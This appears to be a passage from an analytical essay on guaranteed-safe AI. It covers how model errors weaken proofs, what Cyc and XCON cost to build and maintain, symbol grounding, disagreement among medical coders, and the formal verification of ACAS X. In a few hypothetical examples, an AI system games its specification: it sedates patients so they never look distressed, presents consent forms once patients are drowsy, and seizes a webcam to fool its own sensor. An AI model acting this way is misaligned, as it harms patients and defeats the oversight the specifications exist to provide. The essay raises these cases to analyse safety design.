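A model can be proved consistent and still be false. Suppose an engineer types 0.5 instead of 1.05 in axiom 4, so that in the model the motor never runs faster than half the commanded rate. A prover will find no contradiction, because a motor could be that slow. To use the available dose, the engineers let the code accept commands of up to 13.3 millilitres an hour, since half of that is 6.65. The proof that the dose stays within the patient's limit of 7 milligrams an hour is valid, but the real motor can run 5 percent fast, so it may deliver almost 14.

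Measurements in the model would expose the mistake. An entry recording that the motor delivered 6.7 millilitres in an hour when commanded to deliver 6.65 would contradict the false axiom, and a prover could find the conflict at once. Contradictions are useful during development because they show that at least one statement is wrong. Voronkov (2006) used the contradictions in SUMO and the terrorism ontology to judge the quality of the information in both ontologies. Engineers could deliberately add test results to a model to expose false axioms, but this works only for conditions that somebody has measured.

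### What model error does to a guarantee

The bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)ⁿ for a chance ε of model error at each of n steps, shows how quickly small errors add up. For an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, this gives

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so a perfect proof guarantees safety with a probability of only about 37 percent. Other values look like this:

| Chance of model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
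|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | close to 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A thousand steps is about six weeks for a pump that receives one command an hour, but only 100 seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second. To guarantee a 99 percent chance that the robot stays safe for a year, its model could be wrong no more than about once in 30 billion steps.

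These figures are lower limits, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. They also depend on how the errors are spread across steps. Multiplying the probabilities is justified if the chance of error at each step is at most ε *given that the model has been right so far*. If engineers know only the overall chance of error at each step, the errors might never overlap, and the guarantee falls to 1 − nε. For an error chance of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that is zero. At the other extreme, the model might be right at every step unless a single axiom is false, and the chance of that might be one in a thousand. The guarantee is then 99.9 percent however long the pump runs. The same error rate can therefore support guarantees from zero to 99.9 percent, so engineers need to know how errors at different steps are related as well as how often they occur.

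A contradictory model fits no possible world, so it is certainly wrong and the guarantee is zero. A consistent model may still do badly if the AI system searches for the model's mistakes. An error rate measured in ordinary use doesn't account for this search, which could push ε close to 1 in the cases that matter.

### Defect rates

Estimating ε requires experience with models of the same kind, because nobody can calculate it from the axioms. Little of that experience is public, but Adimen-SUMO provides one rough figure. The 21 typos and 17 wrong axioms amount to about 5 serious errors per 1,000 axioms in version 2.4. The true rate was probably higher, because the method tested only some of the axioms and can't detect a false statement that is consistent with the others. At 5 per 1,000, a model with 55,588 formulas would contain nearly 300 serious errors.

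To find out whether people can keep large models correct, researchers would need to publish such rates for models of, say, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 axioms, written and reviewed in comparable ways. They could estimate how many errors the reviewers missed by planting some, as Schulz and colleagues did. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 real ones, the model probably had about 50 real errors, of which they missed about 10. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the planted errors should include false numbers and forgotten exceptions as well as typos.

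If the number of errors per thousand axioms stays level or falls as models grow, more reviewing can make a large model about as trustworthy as a small one. But the rate may rise, because every new axiom can interact with all the existing ones. In that case, builders of safety models would do better to keep them small. The most useful figure would include only the errors that let a verifier approve a dangerous plan, since many others, such as mistakes about orchestras, would not harm a patient on an infusion pump.

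## What it costs to write and maintain formal knowledge

Building a large model by hand means paying people to write it and reviewers to look for errors. Cyc is the obvious project to use for estimating the cost because nobody has written a larger knowledge base of this kind by hand. Cycorp never published full accounts, but enough figures have come out for a rough calculation.

### Eight minutes an assertion

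Lenat and Marcus put the labour on Cyc at 2,000 person-years, or about 50 people for four decades. The financial cost is less certain. Cycorp mentions only "hundreds of millions" in research and development over more than three decades. The usual estimate of $200 million comes from interviews and press reports, and implies a plausible $100,000 per person-year. The count of 30 million assertions comes from similar sources, and Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives about 25 million.

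With 2,000 working hours in a year, the averages are:

2,000 × 2,000 × 60 minutes / 30,000,000 = 8 minutes

$200,000,000 / 30,000,000 ≈ $7

Using the company's own count of 25 million raises them to just under 10 minutes and $8.

Lenat estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes to work out, write, test and debug. At that pace, the staff would have produced 3 million rules, not 30 million assertions.

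Simple facts could explain why Cyc's assertions took an average of 8 minutes each when a rule took 80. Cycorp built a Terrorism Knowledge Base for the US government between 2004 and 2008, with more than 200,000 assertions, such as the year a group was founded. An intelligence specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 of these an hour, or one every 36 seconds. If Cyc contained only rules that took 80 minutes and facts that took 36 seconds, an average of 8 minutes would mean that about 9 percent of its assertions were rules.

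Lenat and Marcus's description of Cyc doesn't fit this explanation well. They write that almost all of its hand-written assertions are general rules of thumb, since Cyc can look up most particular facts elsewhere. But general statements can be short, and one train of thought can produce several. In one of their examples, a staff member reads that someone led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" and notices that readers know the head is the horse's. This leads to separate statements that an animal has a head, has only one, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another animal. The two figures would be easier to reconcile if the 80 minutes covered a whole cluster like this.

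### Whether Cyc became cheaper to write

The same calculation is possible for earlier dates. Lenat reported in 1995 that about a million axioms had taken a person-century. In about 2002, Stanford Magazine reported that the project had taken $60 million and 600 person-years, when Cyc had roughly 1.4 million assertions. The University of Mannheim's lecture slides *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2024) give figures for June 2017.

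| Date | Person-years | Money | Assertions | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100 | not given | 1 million | 12 minutes | not given |
| About 2002 | 600 | $60 million | 1.4 million | 51 minutes | $43 |
| 2017 | 1,000 | $120 million | 21 million | 6 minutes | $6 |
| About 2023 | 2,000 | $200 million | 30 million | 8 minutes | $7 |

The 1995 figure is low partly because the staff were re-entering knowledge in CycL after giving up frames, so they had already done much of the thinking.

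Other estimates show a drop after 2002, with each *new* assertion costing about $5 until 2010 and $0.70 after 2015. By then Cycorp was selling Cyc to businesses. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Cycorp's staff interviewed a client's experts and read the client's documents. The cost probably fell partly because formalising a bank's written procedures is easier than working out what everyone knows about horses, and partly because tools and practice improved.

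But these figures don't fit together. A price of $5 for each new assertion is consistent with an average of $43 in 2002 only if most of the money went on something else. Some of it did, because the same staff also built reasoning modules and did work for customers. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) describes a company of 54 employees that sold services mainly to pay for the knowledge base, and Lenat said that year that perhaps half of its funding pushed the project in the direction it needed to go. Increasing the total labour from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years between 2017 and 2023 would have taken more than 160 people working full time, so the 2017 figure was probably already out of date. New assertions very likely became cheaper, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

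The Mannheim slides also give an early estimate that 350 person-years and 250,000 rules would be enough, or almost three hours per rule. Cyc eventually took about six times the labour and had 120 times as many assertions. So Lenat's team wrote assertions far faster than estimated, and the project overran because it needed so many more of them.

### Crowds and extraction programs

Heiko Paulheim, a computer scientist at Mannheim, compared Cyc with other ways of building a large store of knowledge. In a summary for the Computing Community Consortium (2018), he noted that researchers had measured the coverage and quality of knowledge graphs but not their cost. Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, estimated the price of a single statement in each of these:

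| Knowledge base | How people built it | Cost per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Specialists wrote it by hand | $5.71 |
| Freebase | Volunteers filled in a shared database | $2.25 |
| NELL | A program read web pages | 14 cents |
| DBpedia | Programs extracted facts from Wikipedia | 2 cents |
| YAGO | Programs combined Wikipedia with WordNet | 1 cent |

The Freebase figure depends on some bold assumptions. Paulheim assumed that adding a statement took as long as writing a sentence in Wikipedia, and valued the volunteers' time at the American minimum wage. Even if he was wrong by a factor of five, extracting statements with a program would still be much cheaper than writing them by hand.

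The cheaper statements are also much simpler. A "triple" is a simple link in a knowledge graph, whereas axiom 4 of the infusion-pump model, which covers motor error, needs variables and an inequality. A program can extract only what someone has already written, and Wikipedia has no article on this particular motor's error, so the engineers have to measure it. Their testing may cost thousands of times more than typing the axiom, and none of these estimates includes such testing.

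Formal knowledge can cost far more than $7 a statement when the author has to cover a whole subject correctly. In Project Halo, the teams spent about $10,000 to encode each page of a chemistry textbook.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Dividing a project's total cost by its number of assertions treats each assertion as a one-time expense. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, found that the rules in its expert system XCON needed constant updating. XCON checked customers' orders, added missing parts and worked out how to fit everything together. It reportedly saved the company as much as $40 million a year, which gave Digital a strong reason to keep it up to date.

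*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or twelve every working day. Digital kept introducing new products, and each one changed what could be connected to what.

If revising a rule takes as long as writing a new one, then over T years the total cost is

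first cost × (1 + s × T)

where s is the share of rules that change each year. With s at one half, ten years of upkeep cost five times as much as writing the system did.

XCON still worked well, but developers found it increasingly hard to change. They had often controlled the order in which rules took effect by adding conditions to the rules, so anyone who changed one rule had to know how the change would affect others. Digital developed a new language, RIME, that grouped rules by the subproblem they addressed and made each rule's role explicit, and began rewriting XCON in RIME. XCON had more than 10,000 rules by the time Barker and O'Connor described the company's systems in *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (1989).

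Much of Cyc should age more slowly, since statements such as "horses have heads" are unlikely to need revision. A safety model would contain both lasting knowledge and knowledge that goes out of date. Axiom 3 of the pump model, which multiplies concentration by volume, will never need updating, but axiom 4 may change whenever the manufacturer buys a different motor.

### Upkeep at Cycorp

Cyc's authors also had to decide which microtheory, or context, each assertion belonged in. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran studied this in *Usability of Upper Level Ontologies* (2010), using ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc that Cycorp licensed to researchers. Some of its microtheories were 50 levels down the hierarchy. Every microtheory was also linked directly to the top one, even if it already inherited from it through several others. The clothing microtheory, for example, inherited from the artefacts microtheory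 but also had its own link to the top. This made it hard to see how the microtheories were related. Conesa and colleagues found that even a trained ontologist could easily need several minutes to choose the right one for an assertion.

Several minutes to choose a microtheory is a lot when the average assertion took only eight minutes. At three minutes each, choosing microtheories for 30 million assertions would have taken 750 person-years. The staff presumably avoided most of this by entering many related assertions in one microtheory, but an outsider adding a single fact couldn't do that.

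Changes can also break things that used to work. Jarrold's *Validation of Intelligence in Large Rule-Based Systems with Common Sense* describes a testing system that Cycorp was developing, which included regression tests to catch lost abilities and integrity tests of the knowledge base. According to Cycorp, its staff write down questions that Cyc should be able to answer before adding knowledge on a subject. Once Cyc passes, they write new questions, ideally with help from people outside the project, to check that it can answer more than the ones they prepared it for. Cyc also records who added each assertion, so staff can trace a bad conclusion back to whoever wrote the assertions behind it.

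The software around the knowledge base was apparently in worse shape. A former employee who posts as catpolice called the code the biggest mess they had ever seen "by an order of magnitude". They had spent whole days looking through systems that did similar jobs but were written 20 years apart, with no indication of which still worked. Ontologists ran their own copies of the knowledge base and sent their changes to central copies, which caused trouble when the copies differed too much. Cycorp had nearly finished a version-control tool to deal with this, but few of the staff used it. Most of the programmers dreamed of rewriting the reasoning program from scratch, but it had grown too large. This is one person's account from about 2019, though the writer also praised the company's technical work.

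A much smaller system built on Cyc's design has run into some of the same problems. Nakos and Forbus (2025), in *Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture*, describe a chatbot at Northwestern University that answers questions about courses and events. It reads the department's website every night, so it needs a way to retire old event listings before it repeats them. Each part of the program that talks to users has its own copy of the knowledge base, so the developers added a component that saves new knowledge from one copy and passes it to the others. Nakos and Forbus remark that researchers have paid much more attention to how such systems acquire knowledge than to what should happen to it afterwards.

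Copies outside the company were even harder to keep current. Cycorp released OpenCyc, its free version, in 2001 and expected it to lag two years or more behind the full system. The last release came out in 2012. In early 2017 the company stopped distributing OpenCyc, explaining that the "fragmenting" had led to divergence and that people were mistaking OpenCyc for Cyc itself. Vaelii's *Importing OpenCyc*, the documentation for a program that can load the files, counts about 1.9 million assertions in them. Anyone can still use the files, but Cycorp no longer corrects them.

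### Whether cost grows faster than size

If modelers had to check each new axiom against every existing one, the total work would grow roughly with the square of the model's size. A model of 1,000 axioms has about 500,000 pairs to check, and a model of 10,000 has about 50 million. If modelers can divide the model into modules of limited size with few connections between them, the work might grow only in proportion to the number of axioms.

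Cyc's averages seem to fit the second possibility, or something even better. Between 2002 and 2023 the knowledge base grew about twentyfold while its total cost roughly tripled. But the kind of assertion probably changed over those years, and the totals don't separate new writing from upkeep. No one published error rates that would show whether the later assertions were as good as the earlier ones. XCON's developers, however, found that changes became harder as the system grew, which is a reason to expect costs to rise faster than size in a tightly connected system. They didn't publish the cost per change at several sizes, which would be needed to measure the effect.

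Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, *total* output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the reporting chains grew longer. Davidad's plan to have as many as hundreds of thousands of scientists audit a world model would have to avoid this problem. Auditing may be easier to divide than writing, since two people can check different axioms without first agreeing on which vocabulary to use. But they would still have to agree on what the existing vocabulary means, and someone would have to settle their disagreements.

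Writing a modest model takes a manageable amount of work. At 80 minutes each, 10,000 axioms would take less than seven person-years, and revising half of them every year would occupy three or four people. Measurement, auditing and new proofs would require additional work.

### When a revision voids a proof

Suppose the pump's manufacturer switches to a cheaper motor that can run 8 percent too fast. The engineers change 1.05 to 1.08 in axiom 4. The code still caps commands at 6.65 millilitres an hour for a 70-kilogram patient, so the pump may now deliver 7.18 milligrams, over the limit of 7. The old proof no longer applies to the pump. The engineers can lower the cap to 0.92 × L × w / c, which keeps the dose below 6.96 milligrams, but they have to install the new code and prove it safe.

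A more accurate motor would not have invalidated the proof. If the motor's error can't exceed 3 percent, it can't exceed 5 percent either, so axiom 4 remains true. Engineers lose proofs only when they loosen or replace an axiom, which they must do whenever they discover an exception, such as a kinked tube.

How often this happens depends on how many axioms a proof uses. If a share s of the axioms changes each year, independently of one another, and every change is of the damaging kind, a proof that uses k axioms survives the year with probability (1 − s)ᵏ:

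| Axioms changed each year | Proof using 4 axioms | Proof using 40 | Proof using 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| 5% | 81% | 13% | close to 0 |
| 1% | 96% | 67% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 96% | 67% |

At XCON's rate of change, even the four-axiom proof for the pump would rarely last a year. Real proofs should last longer, because some revisions only tighten an axiom and many axioms describe physics, which doesn't change. A model of a hospital or a supply chain would change at a rate closer to XCON's, because it would have to keep up with new products, staff and procedures.

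Changes to the AI system can also require upkeep, but much less if developers prove things about a simple limit on the system rather than about the system itself. The manufacturer can retrain the pump's neural network as often as it likes, because the proof covers every command the network could give. A proof about how a particular network behaves would lapse each time someone retrained it. A more capable system might still find ways to affect the patient that the model has no variable for, and the engineers would then have to extend the model.

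Good records would also help. Each certificate lists the axioms its proof uses, so a program can find every certificate that depends on a revised axiom. The verifier can then look for new proofs, and AI systems may make the search and the rewriting much less work. People would still need to check that the revised axiom is true and find every pump whose certificate refers to the old version. Until they do, a hospital could be relying on a proof that is valid but describes a motor its pumps no longer contain.

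## What ties the symbols to things in the world

A proof about a pump applies to the pump beside a patient's bed only if the symbols in the model stand for that pump, the drug it delivers and that patient. The connection between a symbol and the object it stands for is called grounding. Critics of Cyc argued that its symbols had no grounding.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more characters. He proposed tying a few basic symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses, and building other symbols from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse".

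Cyc's term for a horse connects to its terms for animals, heads and barns, but not to any horse. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, made a similar criticism of Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan in his 1991 article *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. He argued that a symbol's meaning depends partly on how a system uses it and on the system's situation, so a system has to take part in the world for its symbols to have meanings of their own. An encyclopedia doesn't take part in the world, so its article on horses is about horses only because people read it that way. On this view, Cyc's symbols would also depend on people for their meaning, however many assertions its staff added.

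Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding a knowledge base, and considered the emphasis on bodies rather mystical. *Post-Embodied AI* places Lenat among those who think people can list the common sense that humans learn through their bodies and simply give that list to a machine.

Both halves of their reply hold up fairly well. A physical connection isn't sufficient. For example, a hospital bed with a built-in scale is physically connected to the patient, but if the scale also weighs the mattress, its reading isn't the patient's weight. Language models suggest that a body isn't necessary either, although their words are connected to the world through the people whose writing they learned from.

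Adding axioms to a system like Cyc cannot ensure that only the real world fits them all, and the infusion pump shows why. Axiom 1 requires only that w be positive and stay the same, which is also true of the patient's height in centimetres. If someone enters a height of 170 as w, the code allows commands of up to 16.15 millilitres an hour, and a patient whose limit is 7 milligrams may receive almost 17. The engineers could add axioms about human weights to rule out 170 for most patients. But the weight of the patient in the next bed satisfies every general truth about weight. Only something outside the axioms, such as a nurse who weighs the right person, can connect w to this patient.

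A safety proof requires people to connect each symbol to the right thing, and to do so consistently, even though the pump itself doesn't need to understand what weight is. Neither side in the 1991 debate had measured how reliably people make these connections, but other researchers have since done so for several formal vocabularies.

### Eight experts and a flood plain

*Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes* (Stevens, Lord and colleagues, 2018) tested people who knew the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) unusually well. The researchers invited 16 people listed as contributors to version 1.1, and the eight who completed the survey rated their own expertise at 4.6 out of 5 on average.

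The survey asked the experts to classify 46 things connected with travel, a subject familiar to everyone. Each question named a thing and used it in a sentence, such as "I like drinking a beer with my pizza." The expert then picked a BFO class from a list. The classes exclude one another, so each question should have only one right answer.

On average, only 51 percent of the experts chose the same class as the researchers. The researchers may have been wrong, so they also counted how many experts chose the most popular answer, which was 69 percent. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52. Some of the answers were:

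| Thing | Researchers' class | Experts' most popular class | Experts who agreed with the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist | Role | Role | 100% |
| To wash | Function | Process | 38% |
| Clubbing | Process aggregate | Process | 0% |
| Surface of a pool table | Two-dimensional region | Object boundary | 0% |
| Flood plain | Spatiotemporal interval | Site | 0% |

The disagreement about the flood plain could do the most damage. In BFO, a site persists through time, as a room does, while a spatiotemporal interval unfolds over time, and nothing can do both. If one author classifies the flood plain as a site and another classifies it as a spatiotemporal interval, their combined model contradicts itself, and a verifier could prove any statement from it.

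The results are less bad than the averages suggest. Many answers were close to the researchers' choice, and giving them partial credit raises the average score from 51 to 70 percent. There were nine things on which no expert agreed with the researchers, but seven of them involved regions of space or of space and time, which many models don't need. Some of these questions also came near the end, when the experts may have been tired. All eight experts agreed about a person, a bus driver and drinking a beer, so they would probably have agreed about a patient and an infusion too. They also tended to be less confident about the things they disagreed on, so a modeller's doubts are a useful warning that others may disagree.

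Still, these people had helped develop the ontology and could look up its definitions. Even if BFO's classes are real features of the world, as its developers hold, its own contributors did not reach the same answers.

### The same patient, different codes

Hospitals provide a more practical test, because they employ people to describe patients in a formal vocabulary. One such vocabulary, SNOMED CT, has about 300,000 concepts, many defined by logical axioms. Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007), in *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, sent 319 question-and-answer pairs from 15 studies of rare diseases to three companies that code medical data. The companies' codes showed no significant agreement, even under a very liberal definition of agreement.

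Some of the apparent disagreement might not have been real, since coders can express the same meaning with different combinations of codes. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding*, therefore used a program to rewrite all the answers in a standard form. Even then, the two companies with the most agreement gave equivalent answers for only 33 percent of the items. For any two companies, about half of the answers were related, mostly because one answer was more general than the other.

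Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, looked for the causes of such disagreements. Two medically trained annotators followed written guidelines to code 20 short clinical texts, and two coding experts then prepared a reference answer for each of the 231 phrases. Both annotators matched the reference on 50 phrases, or 22 percent. On another 17, they agreed with each other but not with the experts, so about a quarter of their shared answers differed from the reference.

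Most of the disagreements came from human causes, such as carelessness or a lack of specialist knowledge, and far fewer from the ontology itself. In one text, "MVT qd" meant a daily combination of three cancer drugs, but someone coded it as a daily multivitamin, a mistake that a better definition of "multivitamin" would not have prevented.

Other studies have found much better agreement. In Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, two rheumatologists coded diagnoses from hospital letters and chose identical codes 73 percent of the time. A panel of clinicians judged 98 percent of the doctors' codes good or acceptable. But "acceptable" allowed some loss of detail, and Del-Pinto and colleagues point out that whether a code is acceptable depends on its use. A general code may be fine for counting arthritis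 patients but useless for a safety axiom about one kind of arthritis.

Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018), in *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, had six final-year medical students code 602 items using an even larger collection of medical vocabularies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *Mapping the terminology of the early rescue chain*, a research protocol from 2026, treats 0.80 or more as satisfactory and anything under 0.67 as poor. In both this study and the one with the rheumatologists, agreement fell sharply when one code was not enough:

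| Coders | One code was enough | Several codes were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two rheumatologists (Del-Pinto and colleagues) | 82% identical | 8% identical |
| Medical students (Varghese and colleagues) | Alpha of 0.64 to 0.78 | Alpha of 0.12 to 0.16 |

This is discouraging for safety models, because few of the conditions in their axioms will have ready-made terms. Someone will have to build a condition such as "a patient who has had this drug before and reacted badly to it" out of simpler terms, and other people may build it differently.

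Coders can learn to be more consistent. The students in the study by Varghese and colleagues later had an hour's training with a tool that suggested codes experts had chosen for similar text. Their alpha rose from 0.19 to 0.43 for the entry requirements of clinical trials, and from 0.50 to 0.62 for hospital quality forms. Having fewer codes to choose from also helps. *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses* used a set of 105 diagnostic codes, and its two raters reached a kappa of at least 0.81 on 69 of them, including 0.97 for ordinary high blood pressure.

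Discussion can remove the remaining differences. In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System*, two coders at first chose the same match for only 47 percent of 187 nursing concepts, perhaps partly because they understood terms such as "advising", "counseling" and "education" differently. They then worked towards a consensus and agreed on all 187. But this doesn't show that two other coders would have settled on the same matches.

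Better definitions might help too. Few SNOMED CT concepts have a definition in ordinary language, and the coders in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* had trouble interpreting some that lacked one. Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples*, found low agreement in six languages, whichever vocabulary the annotators used. They suspected that the annotators understood the concepts differently, and suggested that written definitions could help. BFO's experts already had written definitions, however. One describes a continuant as something that keeps its identity through time, but readers still have to decide whether a flood plain does. As with Harnad's dictionary, the definition explains one term using others that people also have to apply.

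### From the scale to the variable

A safety model gets its values from sensors, from programs that estimate what no sensor can measure, or from people. The patient's weight might reach the infusion pump like this:

1. The patient lies on a bed with a built-in scale, which measures the total force on the bed's frame.
2. The scale subtracts the stored weight of the empty bed and displays 70.0.
3. A nurse reads the display and types 70 into the patient's record.
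4. The pump scans the patient's wristband, finds the record and sets w to 70.

The model contains only the number w, not the steps that produced it, and any of those steps can introduce an error. A bag left on the bed might add three kilograms, the display might be set to pounds, or the patient might be wearing someone else's wristband.

The engineers can allow for small errors by distinguishing the true weight w from the entered number v. They add an axiom that w is at least 0.95 × v, and cap commands at 0.95 × L × 0.95 × v / c. For an entry of 70 kilograms, the cap is 6.32 millilitres an hour, so the patient receives at most 6.63 milligrams. This is within the safe limit of 6.65 milligrams for a patient who weighs 66.5 kilograms, the lowest weight the axiom allows.

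The same method works badly for large errors. To protect the 20-kilogram child whose weight a nurse enters as 44, the engineers would have to assume that the true weight might be only 0.45 × v. Every correctly weighed patient would then get less than half the painkiller the specification permits.

A second measurement is a better safeguard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² cases. So if two independent weighings are each wrong once in a thousand times, both will be wrong only once in a million. When only one is wrong, the staff will usually notice that the numbers differ. The calculation doesn't apply if the second nurse copies the first nurse's number or both use the same faulty scale, because the errors are then not independent.

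Weight is still one of the easier variables, because people can settle a disagreement by weighing the patient again. For some drugs, doctors base the dose on lean body weight, which leaves out fat. Hospitals usually estimate it with a formula, so the model also depends on whether the formula suits the patient.

### When a neural network supplies the value

No scale can measure whether a patient is in distress. Some proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would use neural networks to connect human concepts such as distress to physical states. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow safety specifications to come from a learning process. For the pump, engineers could train a network on video of patients to output 1 for distress and 0 otherwise. The specification could then require the pump to call a nurse whenever the output is 1.

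A verifier can prove that the pump will always make the call when the output is 1, but that proof doesn't show that the output will be 1 when a patient is in distress. If most of the distressed patients in the training videos had a nurse at the bedside, the network may have learned to detect nurses. It would then output 0 for a distressed patient who is alone, and the pump wouldn't call anyone, even though the proof would still be valid.

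This is the ontology identification problem again, in the form that Arbital calls unknown representation. The engineers have a symbol, *distress*, and have to find out whether anything in a learned system corresponds to it. The problem is much smaller here because they have to check only one output, and they know where it is. In a fully learned world model, they would also have to find the patient, the drug and the dose among the network's numbers.

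Engineers can test the network on randomly chosen cases. If it makes no mistakes on 3,000 of them, they can be 95 percent confident that it is wrong less than once in a thousand cases of the same kind. But they need to know the correct answer to each test case. If experienced nurses disagree about one patient in five, nobody has answers reliable enough to show that the network is right 999 times in a thousand. The coding studies suggest that such disagreement may be common even among trained people.

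Testing is also less informative if an AI system is searching for plans that satisfy the specification. If the specification required the output to stay at 0 and the system could choose the drugs, it might find that heavily sedated patients never look distressed. Arbital's diamond-maker could exploit the same kind of gap between a sensor's output and what people want it to indicate by seizing its webcam and showing itself pictures.

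### Harm and consent

The remaining gap depends mostly on whether people have an independent way to check the value:

| Variable | What supplies the value | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Flow rate | A sensor in the tube | Collect the fluid for an hour and measure it |
| Body weight | A scale and a nurse | Weigh the patient again |
| Lean body weight | A formula | Scan the patient's body |
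| Distress | A neural network | Ask the patient, if the patient can answer |
| Consent | A signed form | Ask people to judge what the patient understood and wanted |

For the first two, finding what the symbol corresponds to is hardly a problem, because an instrument measures the quantity directly, engineers know roughly how far off it can be, and a different instrument can confirm the result.

There is no such instrument for *harm*. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They say this would need formal definitions of harm and causation, which are hard to write in general, although theoretical proposals exist. They add that one can sometimes define harm for a particular setting.

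The pump's specification limits the drug to L milligrams per kilogram per hour. Staff can measure everything in that rule, but a patient with failing kidneys may be harmed well below the limit because the drug builds up in the body. The engineers can lower L for such patients, but identifying them depends on a diagnosis someone has coded.

*Consent* is harder still. A hospital can reliably record whether a patient signed a form, but a patient drowsy from the painkiller may sign without understanding it, and a frightened one may sign just to please the doctor. If the specification requires only a signature, an AI system could satisfy it by presenting the form after the drug has taken effect. The engineers could add conditions that are easy to check, such as that the patient was awake and had an hour to decide. They could instead have clinicians judge whether the patient really consented, which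 is closer to what people care about, but clinicians might disagree. The engineers could measure how often they disagree by showing several clinicians the same recorded conversations before anyone relies on the variable in a proof.

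## Whether a narrow scope avoids the problem

Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI can reply to Cyc's record that Lenat failed because he wanted to cover everything, whereas a safety model can cover very little. For example, a model for keeping two aircraft apart can use the laws of motion to predict where they will go from their measured positions and speeds, without having to define a concept like consent.

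### Keeping aircraft apart

The best evidence for this reply comes from ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing for large aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb, descend, or limit a climb or descent, but never to turn. It is meant to prevent near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

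ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores. A program calculated the scores by weighing the danger of a collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. The table covers 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice, too many for people to check by reading. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead wrote a small model of the two aircraft and the pilot. They used a theorem prover to prove when each kind of advice is safe, then compared the results with the table.

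In the model, the other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed. The pilot begins to follow the advice within a set number of seconds and accelerates up or down at no less than a set rate, usually a quarter of gravity. Otherwise the pilot may do anything the advice permits.

When the advice is to climb, there is a lowest path that an obedient pilot could fly. Measure everything relative to the other aircraft, so that it stays at horizontal distance r and height h, and let rₙ(t) and hₙ(t) be the pilot's position on the lowest path after t seconds. The advice is safe if, at every time t,

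|r − rₙ(t)| > 500 feet or h < hₙ(t) − 100 feet

The other aircraft must always be off to one side or well below the lowest path. Being above that path isn't enough, because the pilot may climb faster than the minimum. This is another over-approximation, in which one curve covers infinitely many possible flight paths.

The comparison turned up some bad advice. In one case, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they will pass each other in 20 seconds. The pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet a minute, and the other aircraft is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet a minute. If both continue, the pilot gains 660 feet, the other aircraft loses 500, and the pilot passes 560 feet above it. But the table's advice is not to climb. A pilot who levels off at a quarter of gravity gains only about 68 feet, so the other aircraft passes about 32 feet overhead. Later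 advice might still have prevented the near-collision. The ACAS X team independently found the same fault in simulations.

Jeannin and colleagues looked at 196 billion situations in which no earlier advice was in force. In about 15 billion of them, ACAS X gave advice that they couldn't prove safe, although a provably safe alternative existed. Much of this advice was harmless because ACAS X could correct it a few seconds later. When they allowed for one correction and checked the whole table, they found between 32 million and 899 million such cases, depending on how they assumed the pilot would react. They turned some of these into test encounters for the developers.

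A short, readable model can expose mistakes in a controller that nobody can read, which is what guaranteed-safe AI needs. It also took far less work than Cyc. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and a newer method can derive some of the necessary formulas automatically. Researchers still reuse the model. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer its safety theorem to a second description of the safe regions.

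Jeannin and colleagues, however, assumed perfect sensors and checked only the situations listed in the table, not the ones in between, for which ACAS X interpolates. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes another assumption by letting the other aircraft act independently, even in ways that interfere with safety.

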